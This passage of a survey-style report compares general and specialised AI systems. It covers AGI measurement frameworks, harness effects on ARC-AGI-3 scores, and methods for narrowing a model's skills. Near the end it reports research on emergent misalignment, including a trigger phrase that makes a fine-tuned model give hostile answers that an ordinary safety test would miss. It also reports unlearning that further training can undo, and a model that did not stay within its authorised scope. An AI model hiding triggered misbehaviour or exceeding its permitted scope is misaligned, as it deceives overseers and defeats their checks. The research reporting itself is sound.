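A cheaper model can also cost more overall once failures are counted. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, a 2026 experiment with 40 agent tasks, replacing a small model with a large one raised the success rate by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points for about 3 cents more per task. Each additional success therefore cost between 10 and 19 cents, which is very little if a person has to redo failed tasks. Only the largest of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

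### When tasks help or harm one another

Researchers have found that training a model on one task can help it with others, as supporters of general systems expect, but can also interfere with them, as supporters of specialised systems expect.

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration among robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from many kinds of robot and found positive transfer between them. The researchers tested one of Google's robots on skills that were missing from its own recordings but present in those of a different robot. A model trained without the pooled data succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time, and one trained with it succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. Success fell to 42.8 per cent when the researchers removed the other robot's recordings from the training data, so much of the gain evidently came from those recordings.

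Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook measured negative transfer in 2020 by training language models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to 67.7 per cent with 100. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped those with little training text, but adding more left each language with less of the model's capacity. A larger model recovered some of the lost accuracy.

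Model size may therefore explain some of the disagreement. Negative transfer is a strong reason to specialise a small model that has to run on a phone, but a weaker one when the developer can use a bigger model. Some negative transfer remains in bigger models, because limited capacity is only one of its causes.

### What separates the two groups of cases

General models have caught up with specialised systems in contest programming, olympiad mathematics and ARC-AGI-2. The evidence for specialised systems is still strongest in protein structure prediction, chess and weather forecasting.

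| Task | Form of the data | How people check an answer | Value of knowledge from text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Contest programming** | Text and code | Hidden tests | High |
| **Olympiad mathematics** | Text and formulas | Expert markers or Lean | High |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | Small grids | Known answers | Moderate |
| **Protein structure** | Sequences and coordinates | Laboratory experiments | Low |
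| **Chess** | Board positions | The result of the game | Low |
| **Weather** | Very large grids of numbers | Later observations | Low |

An easy, reliable way to check results helps whichever system developers choose to train, specialised or general, so its availability does not distinguish the two groups. Hidden tests let o3 practise programming, and the rules of chess let a specialised system practise chess.

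The form of the data explains more, but the value of outside knowledge fits all six cases better. Developers can write a programming problem or a small grid as text, which general models already process, while a global weather map is far too large. The form of the data doesn't explain chess, because a position fits on one line and language models still played badly in 2025. Outside knowledge helps with programming, since a model trained on textbooks and millions of programs has relevant techniques available when it starts a contest problem. Most writing about chess is of little use for calculating the next twelve moves, and prose about the weather contains almost none of the measurements that GraphCast was trained on.

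Commercial interest is a rival explanation. AI companies sell programming tools and have worked hard on programming and mathematics, whereas few customers need a chatbot that can beat Stockfish without using it. If a developer put similar effort into chess, the gap might shrink a lot, but so much chess training would make the model partly a specialist.

New tasks could help decide between these explanations. Drafting unusual contracts relies heavily on written knowledge, so general models should do well at it even though checking the result is slow. Designing a radio antenna relies on numerical simulation, so a specialist trained on a simulator should keep its lead even if companies start spending heavily on the problem. A general model might win there by writing the simulator and training the specialist itself, which is close to what Drexler expected his development services to do.

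## Measuring capability by part and as a whole

A match between Stockfish and a language model shows which plays better chess, but little about how capable either system is overall. Overall capability also depends on what else each can do and how much the other tasks should count. Several research groups have proposed ways to put narrow and general systems on one scale. They disagree about how much strength at one task should make up for weakness at another, and about whether a system's tools count as part of it.

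### Separate grades for depth and breadth

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI that grades a system on performance and generality. *Performance* is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from September 2023.

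| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0: No AI** | None | A calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| **1: Emerging** | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| **2: Competent** | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| **3: Expert** | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
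| **4: Exceptional** | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| **5: Superhuman** | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system reaches a level only if it meets that level's standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so they placed the models at level 1. The scheme is still current, but these example ratings are out of date because models have improved a great deal since then.

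The scheme grades what a system can do, not how it does it. A collection of narrow services like Drexler's could therefore earn the same rating as a single general model with the same abilities, if someone treats the collection as one system and it can also learn new skills.

The word "most" allows large gaps. Suppose system A reaches the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 10th on the other 40, while system B reaches the 49th on all 100. A counts as Expert and B as Emerging, although someone who needed all 100 tasks done adequately would prefer B. The grade also depends on how the examiner lists the tasks, since counting each programming language separately would favour a system good at code. Morris and colleagues accept that clear grades would require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist.

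The comparison group matters as much as the list. To reach level 2, a program that interprets between Japanese and English has to be as good as the median professional interpreter, which is a high standard. If the comparison group were all adults, almost any working translation program would beat 99 per cent of them.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

Another approach is to test the abilities that tasks draw on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on which human test scores rise and fall together.

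| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **On-the-spot reasoning** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Long-term memory storage** | 0 | 0 |
| **Long-term memory retrieval** | 4 | 4 |
| **Visual processing** | 0 | 4 |
| **Auditory processing** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
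| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A set of separate scores like this is a *cognitive profile*. A developer can learn more from it than from a failed task. If a model writes a bad summary of a film, the cause could be poor vision, memory or writing, and the profile helps the developer judge which to improve. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Tests of this ability include asking the model, on a later day, to recall the user's grocery list or the main conflict in a film the user showed it the previous weekend.

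Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't completely isolate the abilities. For example, only 2 of the 10 points for working memory are for remembering text, and the rest are for sounds, images or combinations of these. GPT-4 scored full marks for text and nothing for the others because the tested model could not see or hear. A model that reads only text could never score above 2 for working memory, however much text it could remember.

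Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This keeps the method from going out of date, but two graders could give the same system different total scores.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, which neither this profile nor Levels of AGI measures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the three approaches measure different quantities, so a system can pass by one and fail by another. The paper considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that only a definition based on task performance would support this claim.

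### When a tool stands in for memory

A model with no long-term memory can still answer questions about last week if software shows it last week's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a *capability contortion*, a workaround that uses one strength to make up for a missing ability. In one of their two examples, developers put a whole project into the model's *context*, the text it can read at once, because it can't store the project permanently. In the other, they connect models to search tools because models recall facts unreliably and make some up.

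Hendrycks and colleagues object that a long context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't work for jobs that take weeks. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an assistant's record grows by 10,000 tokens a day and the assistant rereads all of it every morning. After 100 days the record is a million tokens long, and the assistant has read about 50 million tokens in total. A search tool avoids the rereading, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking up facts in a database as a poor substitute for learning from experience.

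The opposing view is that people also rely on external records. A solicitor who keeps good files doesn't have to remember every client's address, and nobody calls her competence an illusion. A search tool is also an ordinary case of component substitution, in which a machine does the remembering and the model does the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues can't object to separate parts as such, because they suggest that a future memory system might be a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters.

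How well files substitute for memory depends on which part of memory the job needs. Files are good for facts that someone knows to look up, but worse for preferences that an assistant is expected to apply unprompted, an ability on the Hendrycks list. If a user says in March that she never takes meetings on Fridays and asks in June for a meeting "late next week", the assistant will check its files only if it suspects there is a relevant rule. Files may also fail to capture skill. A tutor can write down that a pupil finds fractions hard, but can't easily write down how to notice that the pupil is confused.

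*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes testing a system with all its tools, then with damaged tools, then with none, to tell useful tools from contortions. Reynolds bases the test on the view that intelligence is a *homeostatic property cluster*, philosophers' term for properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many traits partly because they breed with one another. On this view, a system is generally intelligent only if its abilities also hold up when something goes wrong.

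In Reynolds's invented example, two systems both score 80 per cent on retrieving facts with their tools. The examiner then damages the tools and finally removes them. One system falls to 70 and then 65 per cent, so Reynolds counts its tools as extending an ability it already had. The other falls to 45 and then 20 per cent, so he counts its tools as a contortion. He suggests that each drop should be less than 20 points for a genuine extension, and that a first drop of more than 30 points indicates a contortion. He gives no experimental basis for these limits.

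A complete replacement for a component always fails this test, because nothing remains to do the job when the replacement is gone. By Reynolds's rule, a cochlear implant would be a contortion, since a deaf person who switches it off hears nothing, even though they can hear with it on. The test measures how much the host can still do alone, which matters if the tool is likely to break but much less if it is always there.

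Reynolds has a more useful proposal for memory. An examiner teaches a system something and tests it, then retests it in new sessions after one, three and seven days. The index is the average share of the first score that the system retains. A system that scores 80 per cent at first and then 60, 40 and 20 has retained three-quarters, a half and a quarter, so its index is 0.5. Reynolds would forbid tools in the later sessions. An examiner who ran the test both with and without tools could measure how much they contribute, without first deciding whether they are legitimate.

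### How far a strength can offset a weakness

*Compensability* is the degree to which a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another. An ordinary average is fully compensatory, since a ten-point gain in mathematics offsets a ten-point loss in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total could therefore mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

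Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a *generalised mean*. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, it is

*M*<sub>p</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/p</sup>.

The exponent *p* sets how much compensation to allow. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18.

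Fourati applied the formula to the Hendrycks scores. He also averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that the overall score doesn't depend on a single choice of *p*.

| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1 (arithmetic mean)** | 27 | 58 |
| **0.5** | 16 | 50 |
| **0 (geometric mean)** | 0 | 16 |
| **−0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| **−1 (harmonic mean)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over the range** | 7 | 24 |

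GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58 here but 57 in the Hendrycks table. Fourati's results fit a working memory score of 50 per cent, but the Hendrycks table and his own breakdown of that ability both give 40. He may have taken the 50 from an earlier version of the scores. A score of 40 would lower the geometric mean only from 16 to 15.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent instead of 0 on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 61, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55, compared with GPT-5's 16. Partly fixing the worst ability therefore raises the geometric mean far more than perfecting several good ones would.

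However, the 16 is largely an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati replaces the zero with a small floor, and a floor of one-millionth of full marks gives 16. A floor of 1 per cent would give about 39, and a floor of one-billionth would give about 8. He suggests thinking of the floor as the least competence that a test can detect, but no practical test can detect one-millionth. A model that fails all 20 questions on a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. To rule out rates above one in a million, an examiner would need about three million questions.

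Averaging over *p* reduces the problem but does not remove it. GPT-5's score of 24 would fall only to about 22 with a true zero, but would rise to about 36 with a floor of 1 per cent.

A strict mean also depends on where the examiner draws the boundaries between abilities. Reynolds points out that Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had followed it, GPT-5 would have had a single memory score of 20 per cent, the average of 0 and 40. The geometric mean of the resulting nine scores is about 55 per cent. Merging the two abilities would therefore raise GPT-5's score as much as giving it a memory store that worked, with no change to the model. The divisions within an ability matter too. GPT-4 scored full marks on four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero on culture, and Fourati's strict average of the five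 is 6.3 per cent.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 Pro scored roughly 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 on his measure than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance, and results on one kind of puzzle can't show whether a model's abilities are balanced.

How much strong abilities should offset weak ones in the score depends on what people want the system to do. If every job needs all ten abilities, the weakest one limits the result, much as the unimproved part of a program limits its speedup in Amdahl's law, and a strict mean is appropriate. If a company uses the system for many separate jobs, a missing ability affects only the jobs that need it. Poor vision might not affect a translation service, for example, so the arithmetic mean is a better guide in this case.

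Reynolds would keep the ordinary average but change the weights, because he thinks equal weights give a forgetful system too high a score. In his illustrative scheme, based partly on human data, reasoning counts for 14 per cent, speed for 6, and memory storage for 7, which is less than under equal weights. These weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 64, which worsens the problem he wanted to correct.

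### The model or the whole system

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework that also lists ten abilities, but a different set. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is not on the list because it also depends on hardware, though the researchers would still measure it.

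Under the framework, an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. A profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. There is no overall score, so strengths in some abilities can't hide weaknesses in others. The framework has no results yet because several abilities, including learning and metacognition, lack good tests. The researchers also accept that nobody has shown how a weakness in each ability affects practical work.

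They describe a system above the human median on all ten abilities as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each ability separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten. If the abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would be. An AI system could therefore be more versatile than most people and still fail to exceed the median on all ten.

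Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. They argue that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and that outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. People are also tested as a whole, even though the human brain has interconnected modules.

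They concede that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A search tool can also invalidate a memory test, because a system that looks up historical events online is demonstrating its ability to search. Their partial remedy is to give people in the comparison group the same tools.

A harness can have a large effect on results in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 for the same model.

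| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Standard** | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| **Provider Adapter** | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The Provider Adapter harness helped GPT-6 Astra more than extra reasoning did. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, reports that the model scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

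TNW also corrects a comparison that many outlets published, including TNW itself in its launch coverage. They compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol was tested with the Standard harness and Astra with a different one. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the other harness added 37. This split between model and harness depends on which change is counted first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled its scores in July. If the same settings raised Sol from 7.8 to about 23 per cent, the harness would account for only about 15 points of the difference and the model for about 77.

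Both Astra scores are useful. A company that plans to use OpenAI's own software should look at the 99.9, since it was measured on the setup closest to the one the company would buy. A researcher who wants to compare models from different developers needs scores from the same harness. But the Standard harness favors people over models, because a human player remembers their reasoning from one move to the next without having to choose what to write down.

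The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning from the game in progress, which is closer to working memory than to long-term storage, so it probably isn't a contortion in Hendrycks's sense. Neither score measures whether Astra would recall a game a week later.

### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI models with *factor analysis*, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many scores by a few unseen quantities, called factors. With one factor, a model's score on test *i* is

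*x*<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>*g* + *u*<sub>i</sub>,

where *g* is the model's level on the common factor, λ<sub>i</sub> is the test's *loading* and *u*<sub>i</sub> is everything peculiar to that test. If the scores are standardised, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in test scores that the factor explains. A loading of 0.81 means about 66 per cent, and two tests with that loading would have a correlation of 0.66.

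The common factor is usually strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), a single component also explained 75 per cent of the variation across eight tests in Danish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis in which a factor called Artificial General Ability explained 65.6 per cent. A model's parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

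*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The sample was small for so many tasks. Comprehension also correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), so a more general factor could underlie all three. Human abilities have a similar hierarchy in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

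Epoch AI, a research institute, relies on a strong common factor in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1, a model whose ability is 10 points higher should score 73 per cent. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, much as chess ratings compare players who never met. The method works well for models that are either good or bad at most things, but it would work badly for AlphaFold, which can't take most of the tests.

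One would expect a strong common factor in general models. They use one set of parameters for every task, so more data and computing power tend to improve all the scores at once. The finding also fits Ngo's argument that different tasks draw on many of the same faculties.

A correlation between AI systems' scores on different abilities can't show that the abilities are inseparable, because separate abilities can have a common cause. Suppose 100 companies each build two unconnected programs, one for coding and one for translation. Each program's quality depends on the company's budget and on luck, and budget contributes three times as much variance as luck. Coding and translation scores will have a correlation of about 0.75 across companies, yet deleting a company's translation program wouldn't affect its coding program. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor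 could appear in people's test scores even if no general ability existed.

The choice of tests and models also strengthens the factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its result partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. An ability that every model lacks can't appear in the analysis, because scores that are all zero don't correlate with any others. On the Hendrycks scores, that would exclude long-term memory storage. The sample also includes only models that can take every test, which excludes most specialised systems. If researchers added Stockfish and GraphCast, gave them a zero for each test they can't take, and included a few tests of chess and weather forecasting, the common factor would probably be weaker.

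Two abilities can be separable even if their scores rise together across the population, as verbal and arithmetic scores do. The clearest example is the patients described earlier who lost language but kept arithmetic. To find out whether two abilities are separable, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other. ARC Prize made this kind of change when it tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3. It replaced the way the system kept its earlier reasoning but left the model unchanged, and the score rose by 37 points.

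## How a system's scope is set, and whether it holds

A system's permitted scope can be narrower than its actual scope, as when a telephone company allows GPT-Realtime-2 only to translate. Developers can narrow what a system is able to do by changing its training data or its *weights*, the parameters set during training. They can also use instructions, tools and access rights to restrict what it is allowed to do, and the law adds further limits. Limits on ability are usually harder to get around, because a caller can't talk a model into a skill it lacks, but they are also harder to set, because skills depend on one another.

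### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports a case where training a system only on its job, the obvious way to make it narrow, fails. The networks read a string of zeros and ones and had to learn whether the number of ones at certain positions was odd or even. Each of four easy versions used a different 4 of the 64 positions, and the hard version used all 16 of those positions together. A few extra digits showed which version to solve, but the networks had to learn the positions from examples.

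In the hard version, partial progress barely helps a learner. One that tracks 15 of the 16 positions correctly still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the last digit can flip the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. But a network that has learned the four easy versions only has to combine their answers.

Of the 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone. Similar effects might help explain why the best coding models can also answer many questions about Roman history and cooking.

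However, Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. GraphCast also learned to forecast from weather data alone. Broad training probably matters most when a job depends on simpler skills that are hard to learn from the job's own data. For example, a model that drafts contracts needs some arithmetic and common sense, both of which are hard to learn from contracts.

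### Cutting a skill out of a general model

Developers could instead start with a general model and delete what the job doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own units. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of the same puzzle, then *pruned* them, deleting as many units as possible while keeping the ability to solve one family. After a little retraining, the networks could often solve some of the other family too. The amount they recovered varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point, and in some of them pruning alone removed the ability to solve the other family. In a network where pruning alone had left some of that ability, extra training with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero removed it.

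The researchers also pruned a one-billion-parameter Llama language model and retrained it on Python code. For a given amount of training data, this produced a better small Python model than starting from scratch or training a small model to imitate a larger one. After retraining, however, deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The method evidently found no separate set of Python units. Michaud and colleagues showed an efficient way to make a small Python model, but they did not test whether the pruned models could still do other things.

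Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, did measure what their models lost. They had a general model write text on all sorts of subjects and trained it to treat every possible next token in that text as equally likely. At the same time, they trained it normally on medical questions and answers. The training minimises

*L* = λ*L*<sub>forget</sub> + (1 − λ)*L*<sub>retain</sub>,

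where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. When the model's predictions are close to random, software replaces its answer with a fixed refusal. The table gives results for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Medical questions answered correctly** | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| **General knowledge questions answered correctly** | 44.2% | 23.1% |
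| **School mathematics problems solved** | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| **Disguised harmful requests that succeeded** | 29.2% | 0.3% |

The general knowledge test offers four choices, so 23 per cent is no better than guessing. A buyer of a medical system might want something close to this, but the limit was fragile. When Sasaki and colleagues trained one of their models further on 400 general examples, about 40 per cent of attacks succeeded. They conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will train the model again.

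They also tried to train a model from scratch on the material to be kept, and it scored nearly zero. That fits the puzzle result but is a weak test, because a question-and-answer set of this size is probably too small to teach a model English.

### Keeping a subject out of training

If a model never learns a subject, its developers don't have to suppress that knowledge later. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine. They trained a small classifier to mark medical words and phrases, and kept the models from learning to predict them. In the most effective version, they also hid the marked words from the models. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was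 much less effective, leaving a model as good at medical text as an ordinary one trained with a thirtieth of the computing.

The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than usual on biology, but not noticeably worse on other sciences or on subjects outside science. However, medicine was a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge that developers would want to remove, because the models were too small to show that knowledge.

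Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training pages. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this problem by giving a subject its own removable parameters. In each layer of a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. In a related experiment, unlabelled text also tended to change the parameters reserved for its subject, so less of the material that the labels missed affected the rest of the model.

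The model needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance. It also did worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on everything, as did a model trained without the biology articles.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once by adding separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Any combination can be switched on, so one training run gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of the model, and a laboratory could use one with the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off. General performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model, and the method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

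When labels covered only half of the training data, the modules removed a subject more effectively than filtering did. With its module off, a model performed as well on that subject as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that removable parameters also let developers keep the full model for trusted users.

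Removing one subject from a model often weakens its knowledge of related subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts of mixture-of-experts models, and reports that removing them mainly affects knowledge of adjacent subjects. *DETER* (2026) goes further than filtering by training models away from medical text. Limiting this training to medical words did less damage to knowledge of biology but made medicine easier to relearn. Some overlap may be unavoidable, since people need much the same knowledge to make a vaccine as to make a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate such abilities cleanly.

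It is hard to measure how long the limit lasts. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, and the model with removable parameters needed 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it needed only 13 million. But in *DETER*'s largest models, with about a billion parameters, the limit lasted for only 100,000 tokens of medical text with filtering, and about 2.1 million with the stronger method. The gap between 85 million and 100,000 is far too large to come from the choice of filter alone. Such figures can be used to rank methods within an experiment, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much work a determined attacker would need to do.

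All of these methods except exclusive unlearning remove one or a few subjects from a model that otherwise stays general. They suit a developer who already knows which subjects are dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. A model trained on enough chemistry and engineering might infer some of what a filter removed.

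### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a general model for one job can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

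The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary safety test would have missed them.

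Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse most of it.

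In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train a model on the narrow task without causing broad misalignment. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward, so the training may amplify tendencies the model already has.

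These experiments deliberately used bad examples. Training a model on good medical advice is less risky, but it can still make the model more willing to answer harmful questions. Before trying exclusive unlearning, Sasaki and colleagues trained four models on ordinary medical questions and answers. All four became more likely to answer plainly harmful questions, and OLMo 2's rate on one set rose from 0.9 to 13.4 per cent. A developer who specialises a general model therefore has to retest how it behaves outside its intended job, as well as checking its skill at that job.

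### Instructions and access rights

Most companies leave the model unchanged and limit what it may do. An instruction such as "only translate" is the weakest limit, because the model may misinterpret it or someone may persuade the model to ignore it. Access rights are stronger. An agent that can read a calendar but not edit it can't delete a meeting, even if someone asks it to. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, meaning that each user or program gets only the access its job requires.

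Access rights block only the routes that someone thought of. A company might stop an agent from sending email but leave it able to post the same message through a web form. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

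Tools can also undo limits set in training. A model that never learned medicine can read a medical article if it has a search tool. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that filtering training data doesn't protect against information supplied this way, and they recommend combining filters with safeguards on the finished model. A developer who filters out a subject would also have to check what the search tool can find.

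### What European law counts as general

The European Union's AI Act sets scope both by intended use and by capability. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and the Act uses it to decide whether the system is high-risk. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its provider puts it on the market. A provider can therefore change a system's intended purpose by revising its documents, but has to change the model itself to take it outside the general-purpose definition.

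"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is likely to qualify as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup>.

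Engineers estimate the number of operations used in training as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated total is 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>. Training the same model on 4.4 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold, although its range of tasks would hardly change.

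The Commission therefore excludes a model that can do only a narrow range of tasks from the definition, even if it passes the threshold, as Slaughter and May point out. The Commission's examples include a model trained only to transcribe speech and, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), one for weather modelling. The article criticises the classification as still vague.

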